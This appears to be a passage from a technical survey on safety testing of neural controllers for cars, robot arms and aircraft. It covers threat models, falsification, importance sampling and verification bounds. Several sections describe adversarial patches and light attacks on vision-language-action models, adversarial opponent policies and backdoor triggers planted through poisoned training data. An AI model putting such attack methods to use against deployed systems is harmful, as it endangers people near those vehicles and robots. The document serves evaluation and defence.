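The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, grades severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 to E4. An analyst can look up how often it rains, but an attacker chooses when to act. The industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, therefore rates how feasible an attack is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it takes.

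Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a severity grade. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on two driving models, uses CARLA's standard driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, while one that finishes after running two red lights without hitting anyone scores 49.

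The attacker's access can matter as much as the size of the patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) considers both an attacker who has the robot's network and one who can only submit pictures and instructions and see the resulting actions. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the beginning of a run, and the patch then stays the same for the rest of it. In a transfer attack, an attacker with no access to the target network designs a patch on a similar public network and hopes it also works on the target. If a network's weights are public, as OpenVLA's are, a defence that works only against attackers without the weights gives little protection.

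### Where the list of threats comes from

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) find threats by working backwards from harm. They name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw the control loop. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look throughout the loop for causes of each dangerous case.

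One case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* is a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS signal. If it loses contact, it should retrace its path and land. The hazards include flying too close to a surface, hitting mine equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. An STPA of the return flight might produce these cases:

- The drone loses contact and doesn't turn back.
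- It turns back along a tunnel that a vehicle now blocks.
- It turns back too late for its battery.
- It stops too soon and lands where people are working.

For the blocked tunnel, the analysts would ask why the network might miss the vehicle. Dust could be covering the lens, a lamp could be shining into the camera, or the training pictures might all have shown empty tunnels. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, uses the term triggering condition for something in a scenario, such as the lamp, that sets off hazardous behaviour. The lamp could be on a miner's helmet, or somebody could be using it to try to blind the drone. Testers can use the same light for both cases, but the limits on the light and the drone's chance of encountering it are different.

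Analysts can only find causes within the control loop they have drawn, so if their diagram starts with the finished network, they will miss causes involving whoever supplied its training data.

### Eight classes of threat

| Threat | Source and access | Where it enters | Limits a test has to state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural faults and unusual conditions | weather, wear, accidents | sensors, scene or plant | ranges within the operational design domain |
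| Interference with sensors | someone close enough to aim light, sound or radio signals | sensor | power, distance and duration |
| Altered objects | someone who can put an object in view | scene | size, position, viewing distances and angles |
| Small digital changes | someone who can alter data after the sensor | observation | largest change to each number |
| Hostile agents | another driver, pedestrian or robot | scene, over many steps | permitted movements |
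| Poisoned data and hidden triggers | someone who can add training data | weights, during training | share of the data, form of the trigger |
| Compromised model files | someone who can replace a file | weights or the code that loads them | which files, and when |
| Wrong objectives | the developer, by mistake | training or scoring | effort spent on exploiting the objective |

A robot controller can fail under ordinary conditions, without an attacker. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. The newer *ΔWAM* succeeds in 96.2% of such trials, so developers can fix at least this weakness. *LIBERO-Plus* also simulated camera failure by blacking out the images. Three models with a second camera on the wrist succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials when only the main camera was black, but almost always failed when both were.

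An attacker can also interfere with a sensor directly. *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists projected light and sound among the attacks on robots' vision. Such signals corrupt the data before any digital processing (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026), so encrypting the link between camera and computer doesn't help. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) found that even a plain spotlight easily disrupted a robot model in simulation. Training on altered pictures seemed to solve the problem, but experiments on a real robot showed that the model had only learned to ignore colour. Tests of a defence against light should therefore include tasks that depend on colour, such as choosing the red block.

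The most studied altered object is the adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to mislead a network. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced EDPA, a patch attack that requires no knowledge of the robot arm. *VLAGuard* (2026) compared it with a patch of random content. OpenVLA failed in 23.2% of trials without a patch, 49.5% with the random patch and 100% with EDPA. About a third of the extra failures under EDPA therefore required only an obstruction, not an optimised pattern.

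Patches can also work on tasks they were not designed for. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) optimised patches on one group of simulated tasks and tested them on four. One type of patch reduced average success to 2% for OpenVLA and 21% for π0. Adding a second robot arm to the scene reduced average success to 4% and 45%, respectively.

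### Two threats as perturbation sets

To test or prove a property, an evaluator needs to know exactly which altered inputs count. Together, they form the perturbation set. Let $x_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Most cameras store 256 levels of brightness, so a limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change by eight levels:

$$S_{\text{pixel}}(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le 8/255 \ \text{for every } i\,\}$$

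For a patch with pattern $\delta$, let $T$ be the transformation that draws it as the camera would see it from a particular distance and angle. The altered picture is

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} T(\delta)_i & \text{if the patch covers pixel } i \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The perturbation set could, for example, contain every such picture for any printable pattern up to 0.5 m wide, seen from 10 to 50 m away and up to 30° to either side. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) specifies its threat similarly, with a limit on the patch's visible area and a range of random placements.

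A proof for the pixel set usually doesn't cover the patch, because the patch can change a pixel by much more than the set allows. In a picture of 50,000 pixels, for example, a patch might cover 2,500, or 5%. The pixel set allows all 50,000 to change, but each by only about 3% of the full range. The patch can turn a black pixel white, which is 32 times that limit.

A simplified steering network shows how large the difference can be. Suppose its output is a weighted sum of the pixels, with a weight of 0.01° for the 2,500 pixels where the patch goes and 0.001° for the rest. The largest steering error within the pixel set is

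$$\frac{8}{255}\,(2{,}500 \times 0.01 + 47{,}500 \times 0.001) \approx 2.3°$$

while a patch that changes its pixels by the full range can cause an error of $2{,}500 \times 0.01 = 25°$. Raising the pixel limit to 255/255 would include every patch, but also every other picture, including pictures of different roads. No single steering angle is right for all of them. A proof for patches doesn't cover faint changes across the whole picture either.

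The sets also differ over time. If the 8/255 limit applies to each frame, an attacker can choose new changes for every frame. A printed patch keeps the same pattern while its image grows as the car approaches. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 0.5 m patch is 10 pixels wide at 50 m and 50 pixels wide at 10 m. A car at 50 km/h covers those 40 m in 2.9 seconds, so at ten frames a second the same pattern has to work in about 29 frames. A specification for a patch should therefore describe a whole run.

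Wong and colleagues accounted for perspective, blur and the simulator's lighting, which bleached the patch's colours in daylight. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), which tested a patch attack on five robot controllers, also modelled objects passing in front of the patch. Other studies paste the patch at a fixed position in the digital image, so their results don't show that a printed patch would be as effective.

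### From a misread frame to a failure

A car takes time to respond to its steering. At 50 km/h, a 1° error in the wheel angle moves a car with 2.8 m between its axles sideways by about 6 mm during one 0.1-second frame. The controller can correct this easily if its output for the next frame is right. If the error lasts for 2 seconds, the car moves 2.4 m, far enough to enter the next lane. The displacement grows roughly with the square of the time, so 20 wrong frames in a row move the car about 400 times as far as one.

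Many early attack studies tested only whether an attack made a model misread a camera frame. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested representative attacks on stop-sign detection in a complete driving system, and none caused a traffic violation. The attack designs left out the vehicle's motion and used unrealistic sign sizes.

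Commercial cars were harder to fool as well. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published methods of hiding signs on four models of car. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. That is a success rate of 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that these cars remember a sign once they have detected it, until they pass it. If an attack fools the detector with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

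$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{show a false sign}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the moments were independent, then with $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, hiding would succeed 35% of the time and a false sign would almost always appear. They are unlikely to be independent, because the patch and the light stay the same, so the true rate for hiding could be anywhere up to 90%.

Other software can also overrule a misled network. Two of the driving programs that Wong and colleagues attacked steer towards the next GPS point on the route if the network's path points too far away from it. An attack meant to steer the car out of its lane had to get past such rules as well as mislead the network. Attacks that made the car stop worked on more of the programs. A route-following rule can therefore protect a car, but it also makes a test less informative about the network, as in Bench2Drive.

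A short attack can also do lasting damage. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) exposed OpenVLA-OFT to an EDPA patch in simulation, then removed the patch and let the robot continue for its remaining time. They compared these runs with three controls: a random patch, random action errors of the same size, and errors of the same size in one constant direction. After exposure to the EDPA patch for five chunks of actions, or two seconds, the robot completed 36.2% of a set of long tasks, compared with 95.7%, 89.9% and 87.0% for the respective controls. The size and persistence of the errors therefore don't explain the damage, and Wu and colleagues did not identify what does. No objects left the workspace and every failed run ran out of time, so a longer time limit might have allowed some to succeed.

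The speed of the response also matters. Wu and colleagues trained a replacement controller to cope with patches and switched it on while a new patch was still in view. Success on the long tasks rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the replacement took over after one chunk, but only to 20.5% when it took over after five.

### Opponents that exploit a controller

An attacker may not need to alter any object or data. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied games between two simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained for hundreds of millions of steps against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. They could observe the runner's actions but not its weights.

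The new blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1%, so odd movement alone was not enough to beat the runner. A runner that could not see the blocker's position won 99% of the games against the new blocker but lost more often to the normal one. Training the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. Another blocker, trained against the improved runner, then tripped that runner and won at least as often as the first new blocker had.

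Superhuman ability didn't prevent such failures in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs. Expert players could learn the opponent's strategy and beat KataGo themselves.

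Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Training KataGo on examples of the attack reduced the original opponent's win rate to zero, but after further training that opponent won 92% of its games. After nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn, a new opponent using less than 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of its games. The third defence, a different type of network, also lost to the same kind of attack. A defence that stops a known attack may fail against the next one, so evaluators should train new attackers against the defended system.

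Driving differs from Go because even a perfect driver can't avoid every deliberate collision. A useful threat model limits the other vehicles to physically possible movements and counts only crashes that a reference driver could have avoided. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) added hostile vehicles to tests of UniAD and VAD. In one junction scenario, UniAD's planned path began to turn away but the car still crashed, while VAD took no evasive action.

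### Data, files and objectives

An attacker plants a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in the network's weights by adding training recordings in which a particular object is in view and the action is wrong. The network learns to repeat that action whenever the object appears, but works normally in other scenes. If the object appears by chance in one scene in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of including it.

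The wrong action can also be hard to notice. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes an attack called SilentDrift, which spreads small errors over a chunk of actions. For example, a 1 mm error in each of 16 steps moves the gripper 16 mm off course, although each step looks normal. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists SilentDrift and another backdoor, Flow-Hijack, as tested only in simulation. Developers can test their own screening by planting a harmless trigger in a copy of the training data and checking whether the screening catches it.

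An attacker might also replace the model file after the tests. Files in some formats can run hidden code when a computer loads them. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole file, lets the operator confirm that the installed file is the one the evaluators tested. The fingerprint can't reveal a trigger that was already in the file during the tests.

A developer who sets the wrong objective causes the problem by accident. For example, training a car to maximise Bench2Drive's original comfort score would teach it to stand still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues replaced that score with one based on distance travelled, whose correlation with time spent standing still is only 0.06. Evaluators can look for such flaws by training a controller only to maximise the score and watching what it does.

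### Attackers or ordinary change?

Evaluators disagree about how to divide limited testing time between deliberate attacks and ordinary changes in conditions. The best argument for testing ordinary changes is that controllers encounter them more often. Suppose a delivery robot meets low sun on one trip in 20 and fails on one in 1,000 of those trips. Suppose it also meets a hostile patch on one trip in a million and fails on half of those. The sun then causes one failure per 20,000 trips, and the patch causes one per two million. Ordinary changes can also do as much damage per encounter as attacks. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) found that unusual conditions, misleading text in the scene and patches had comparable effects on OpenVLA.

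Attacks should be tested partly because an attacker can make the patch appear on more than one trip in a million. If somebody publishes the pattern and people put it up along one trip in a thousand, the patch causes one failure in 2,000 trips, ten times as many as the sun does. Every robot with the same weights has the same weakness, and tests with random disturbances don't reveal it. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT completed 80% of the long tasks with a random patch in view but 9% with an optimised one. Gleave and colleagues note that testing against hostile opponents can uncover unexpected failures even where nobody intends harm.

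For a robot arm in a locked factory, ordinary changes in conditions deserve most of the testing effort, because few people can reach the arm and many models still fail when the camera is moved. Cars on public roads also need tests against printed objects, lights and hostile drivers, even before anyone has reported an attack, because such attacks require little access and a failure can kill. More test runs would help little against poisoned data and replaced files, so the effort is better spent controlling who can change the data and files.

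## How are rare failures found?

A threat model or an operational design domain defines which conditions are in scope, but testers must still find the few that make the controller fail. They can't list these failures by inspecting the network part by part, because no single weight or layer handles cyclists or wet roads. Testing only unusual conditions isn't enough either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

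Many failures also depend on a sequence of events. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated crash that began when a vehicle cut in and made the tested car brake. Nothing critical happened for 2.8 seconds, and then a vehicle from behind changed lane and caused the crash. In that simulation, each of the eight nearest vehicles had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which gives about $10^{12}$ combinations at each step and about $10^{1215}$ in a ten-second run.

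A failure is one run that violates the specification. A failure mode is a group of failures with the same cause, such as braking too late when the vehicle ahead stops hard. One failing run doesn't show how large its failure mode is. A crash might happen only when the gap to the vehicle ahead is between 14.1 and 14.3 m, or at any gap below 20 m.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a directed search for a run that violates the specification. Corso, Moss and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). The tester writes the specification in a formal language, chooses a number that measures how far a run is from violating it, and adjusts the test conditions to make that number smaller. The tester needs only a simulator, so the size of the network doesn't matter much.

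The most common language for such rules is signal temporal logic. It combines measured quantities, such as distances and speeds, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Take a car that must stay at least 2 m behind the vehicle in front for ten seconds. If $d(t)$ is the gap in metres at time $t$, the rule is

$$\Box_{[0,10]}\,(d(t) - 2 \ge 0)$$

where the box means "always". The margin of a run, which researchers call its robustness, is the value of $d(t) - 2$ at the worst moment:

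$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 10}\,(d(t) - 2)$$

A positive margin means that the car kept the rule, and a negative margin means that it broke it.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, 30 m apart. The front car brakes to a stop at a constant rate, which the tester can set between 0 and 8 m/s². The tested car starts braking one second after the front car does, and slows at 6 m/s² until it stops.

| Braking of the front car | Smallest gap | Margin |
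| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m/s² | 24.0 m | 22.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 7 m/s² | 5.2 m | 3.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1.7 m | −0.3 m |

The first three runs pass, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures would have no reason to search in one direction rather than another. The margins fall steadily, and a search that follows them finds the violation on its fourth run. Only braking above about 7.9 m/s² breaks the rule, so a tester who picked values at random would need 76 runs on average.

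A real search has far more to adjust. If the front car can change its acceleration every tenth of a second for ten seconds, each run has 100 numbers to adjust. The margin may also have several low points separated by safe runs, and a search that only accepts smaller margins stops at the nearest one. Simulated annealing, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues survey, therefore sometimes accepts a safer run. It makes a random change to the current run, keeps the change if the margin falls, and otherwise keeps it with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the increase in the margin. With $\beta = 1$ per metre, it accepts a run that is 2 m safer about 14% of the time. Reducing this probability as the search goes on lets it settle at a low point.

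Other methods use the simulator's state. A path planner grows a tree of situations from the starting point towards a crash, which requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run. Reinforcement learning trains an opponent to choose each disturbance based on the current situation, as in the humanoid games. It works better when runs are long, but it needs many runs.

The choice of units can misdirect any of these searches. In aviation, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Either separation is enough for safety, so the margin is the larger of the two amounts by which the distances exceed their limits. For aircraft 900 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, these amounts are 400 and 200 feet, so only horizontal distance affects the margin when the changes are small. If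 the tester divides each amount by its limit, they become 0.8 and 2, and only vertical distance matters.

### The most likely failure

A search that minimises the margin may find a crash that no controller could have prevented, such as one with an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failing run. If $x$ is the sequence of disturbances in a run and $p(x)$ is its probability in ordinary use, the aim is to find

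$$\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{among runs that violate the specification}$$

The search receives a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty based on how far it misses one. Each step also adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the total reward, so less likely disturbances lower the total more. Suppose one crash needs a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first crash and −9.0 for the second, so the first scores higher, even though its single event is rarer than any of the other three.

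Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read. Their search chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, which determined the pilots' manoeuvres, and built a tree of the choices that looked most promising. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Given the same computing time, random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

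In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer applied the same method to their taxiing network.

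Lee and colleagues got the 18% by starting from encounters that were likely to end badly and steering them towards collisions, so it is not a collision rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 0.017% of almost six million simulated encounters without such steering. The ranking of failures depends on the probability model. The simulator left out the early warnings that pilots get about nearby traffic, so it made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are.

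### Estimating a one-in-a-million probability

A release decision usually needs to know how often failures happen, as well as what they look like. The simplest way to estimate this is to draw $N$ runs at random from ordinary conditions and count the failures. If the true failure probability is $P$, the typical relative error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{N P}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N P}}$$

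For a relative error of 10%, $NP$ must be 100, so the tester has to see about 100 failures. At a failure probability of one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. If each run takes a minute, one computer needs 190 years.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws runs from an altered distribution $q$ instead of the ordinary distribution $p$, and gives each run a weight:

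$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose the car in the following-distance example fails only when the front car brakes extremely hard, which happens in one run in a million. The tester raises this to one run in ten. Each failure is now 100,000 times too common, so its weight is 1/100,000. About 1,000 of 10,000 test runs fail, and the estimate is

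$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.00001}{10{,}000} = 0.000001$$

which is correct. A relative error of 10% now needs only about 900 runs.

The method can mislead if the altered distribution neglects a failure mode. Suppose the car also fails when the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal a stationary van, which happens in two ordinary runs per million. The true failure probability is then three in a million. The tester didn't think of the van, and the altered traffic happens to make it ten times rarer. A test of 10,000 runs has only a 0.2% chance of including it, so almost every test gives an estimate of one in a million with a misleadingly small error. If the van does appear, its weight is 10, and the estimate jumps to about one in a thousand. The estimates would average to the true probability over a very large number of tests, but an evaluator has only one.

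Corso and colleagues recommend looking for large weights as a sign of a poor altered distribution. This check misses any failure mode that never appears in the runs, because there is no weight to inspect. If the altered distribution makes some failure impossible, the estimated failure probability is too low, even when averaged over many tests. Drawing half of the runs from ordinary conditions is a useful safeguard, since no weight can then exceed 2.

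Long runs are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Making the disturbances at each of 100 steps 10% more likely changes the run's weight by a factor of about 14,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a way to choose the altered distribution at each step based on the current situation. According to the paper, falsification tends to converge on a single failure, whereas estimating a probability requires exploring all the ways to fail.

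### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In a *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move. Only selected vehicles depart from normal driving, and only at selected moments, which keeps most of the step weights at 1. Training such traffic is hard because nearly every moment on the road is uneventful. In one experiment, they discarded the 99.3% of steps that had no bearing on a crash, and learning then succeeded where ordinary reinforcement learning had made no progress.

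On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. Ordinary traffic needed about 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, and the trained traffic needed 91,000, which is about 2,100 times fewer. For full trips of 25 km the speed-up was about 940. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 and 117 tests, against a requirement of more than 20 million in ordinary traffic, and this is the source of the often-quoted speed-up of 100,000. (Nobody drove the 20 million.)

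These figures compare numbers of tests and leave out the computing needed to train the traffic. They also rest on several assumptions:

- The model of ordinary driving is accurate, since every weight depends on its probabilities.
- Every crash that is possible in ordinary traffic remains possible in the trained traffic.
- Other vehicles and the shape of the road are what matter. The study did not vary the weather, roadworks or road signs.
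- A lane change by another vehicle takes one second.

An error in the training procedure alone can make the estimate wrong. When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the same policy they were training, tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. They found the error by comparing their estimate with one from ordinary simulation, which would be far too slow for a very safe car.

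The same group later built *TeraSim* (2025), a simulator that adjusts the frequency of dangerous behaviour to match real accident statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues used it to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on simulated city streets in daylight and good weather. They estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed this.

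The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator's designers had calibrated it to accident data. The comparison also doesn't test how people would react to an automated car that drives oddly. Autoware crashed once every 330 miles, so testing it didn't require a faster method; plain sampling would reach a 10% error in about 33,000 simulated miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles, which is where the speed-up matters.

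A fixed list of situations exposed most of Autoware's weaknesses. The car failed 8 of 14 basic tests, where a single collision counted as a failure. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, as in Tempe, it hit them in 79% of runs. In unprotected left turns it collided in only 7 of 273 runs (2.6%), so a tester who tried ten would probably have seen no collision.

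### Scenarios from language models

Training simulated traffic takes a lot of driving data, and people still have to choose which kinds of scene to simulate. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to propose scenes from written descriptions. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes ChatScene, which uses GPT-4 to turn a description of a dangerous situation into a script for the CARLA simulator. The pipeline in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns a report of a real crash into thousands of variations in weather, timing and behaviour. The paper lists faulty syntax and illogical scenes among the problems of earlier language-model methods.

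In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a small language model writes scenarios in bulk, and a stronger one advises it when progress stalls. On average, 90.79% of attempts produced a collision. *TrafficAlign* (2026) reports collision rates up to 10.8% higher than ChatScene's across three driving models. Neither number measures how many different weaknesses the tester has found, because 900 versions of the same rear-end crash count as 900 collisions. *Teach-to-Crash* is designed to avoid near-duplicates, but a tester would have to group similar crashes to know whether it succeeds.

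Some collisions are also useless because no driver could have avoided them. *SaFeR* (2026) compared several generators, most of them without language models, and the one with the highest collision rate produced mostly unavoidable crashes. In the runs used to measure collision rate, the tested car replayed a recorded path and couldn't react. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) counts a scenario as successful if its script runs and causes the intended type of collision, so an unavoidable crash with a van that appears out of nowhere could count.

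*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) has the best measured control over unrealistic cases. A language model drafts each scenario as a temporal-logic rule that states which vehicle may do what, and in which order. Separate software checks the rule, computes the movements and accepts or rejects the result. Of the 204 accepted scenarios, 203 passed independent validity checks, an error rate of 0.5%. Without the required order of events, 41% of the cut-ins turned into collisions with a car that had not yet reacted. Filtering out bad scenarios did not ensure full coverage, as the method produced valid scenarios for 11 of 16 standard types of pre-crash situation.

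The scenarios a language model proposes come without reliable probabilities, so a collision in 90% of them doesn't show how often the car would crash on the road. To estimate that, the tester first has to find out from traffic data how common each situation is, and then use importance-sampling weights or a table of conditions. *TrafficAlign* also used its scenarios as training data and cut the average collision rate on held-out scenarios by up to 36.1%. As with the Go programs, the next test should be a new search against the retrained model.

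### Sorting failures and counting the unseen kinds

After a successful search, the tester may have thousands of failing runs and needs to know how many problems they represent. Lee and colleagues sorted theirs by hand into groups such as badly timed altitude crossings and pilots who first moved against the advice. Few of the near-collisions had a single cause, so the groups overlapped. In the crossing described above, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover.

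A tester can separate the causes by replaying a failing run and removing one disturbance at a time. If the crash still happens without the turn, the turn wasn't necessary. The tester can then vary what remains to see how wide the failure mode is. In the following-distance example, the car broke the rule only when the front car braked at more than 7.9 m/s², which covers 1.3% of the range tested. If a slightly slower computer delayed the tested car's response from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, the car would break the rule at anything above 6.8 m/s², about 15% of the range.

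Grouping also makes it possible to estimate how many kinds of failure are still missing. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet drives for 10,000 hours under ordinary conditions and 50 kinds of failure occur exactly once. Now leave out one hour, chosen at random. A kind that occurred only in that hour would have been new to somebody who had seen the other 9,999. Each of the 50 kinds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the omitted hour, so the expected number of new kinds in an hour is

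$$\frac{50}{10{,}000} = 0.005$$

or one new kind every 200 hours. Kinds that occurred many times don't enter the calculation. A fleet of 1,000 cars would meet about five new kinds in its first hour on the road, though the rate would then fall as the list grew.

The estimate requires the next hours to resemble the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to a new city. It also fails for runs from a directed search, which repeats whatever kind of failure the search is good at finding. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind of failure. If every failure is labelled "collision", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. Counting a crash with a red van and a crash with a blue van as different kinds raises it. The tester should therefore fix the definitions before counting. Even a good estimate doesn't measure how severe the unseen failures will be.

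### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues point out that when their search finds no near-collision, there may be no way to reach one from that starting position, or the search may have missed it. Their search found more near-collisions when they gave it more computing time, so a tester who stopped early would have recorded some dangerous encounters as safe.

More runs don't remove the doubt completely. In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) study networks that steer spacecraft and stress that any finite set of runs leaves the points between them untested. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly the runs fill the space of possible disturbances, such as the size of the largest empty region. These measures are useful when there are few disturbances. With 20 disturbances, a grid of ten values for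 each has $10^{20}$ points, so any practical number of runs leaves almost all of the space empty.

A tester can measure how good the search is by planting faults. If the tester makes 20 copies of the controller, each with a different known weakness, and the search finds 18 of them, then finding nothing in the original is some evidence that it has no such faults, but it is little evidence if the search finds only three. The test is fair only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, which nobody can check in advance.

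The same search can also be used to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues looked for near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. They found 28, which came from 10 of the 2,700 starting positions. They also found 39 near-collisions that happened only with TCAS, from 22 starting positions. This agrees with earlier random simulations in which ACAS X was safer, but in the 28 cases, replacing TCAS with ACAS X would introduce a danger.

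A directed search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure probability, however many runs it used, because the runs are not random samples of ordinary use. A million of them may have tested the same small region where the controller doesn't fail. Random runs from ordinary use without a failure do support such a limit, and a proof can cover the inputs between those tested.

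## What error bounds can be proved?

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof covering every input in a stated set. Most verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound, and both can be shown in an example small enough to work by hand.

### Three bounds for one small network

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

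Interval arithmetic bounds $y$ by passing a lower and an upper limit through the network one step at a time. Both $a+b$ and $a-b$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is valid, but no input reaches it. The first ReLU outputs 2 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the second ReLU then outputs 0. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as if they had separate inputs.

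A linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it. If a unit's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the lowest such line gives

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the line is $z/2 + 1$. Adding the lines for the two units gives

$$y \le \frac{a+b}{2} + 1 + \frac{a-b}{2} + 1 = a + 2 \le 3$$

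The $b$ terms cancel, which is why the bound improves from 4 to 3. To get the exact answer, consider each unit separately when it is on (its input is positive) and off. In each of the four cases the network is an ordinary linear formula:

| $a+b$ | $a-b$ | Output | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | positive | $2a$ | 2 |
| positive | negative | $a+b$ | 2 |
| negative | positive | $a-b$ | 2 |
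| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2.

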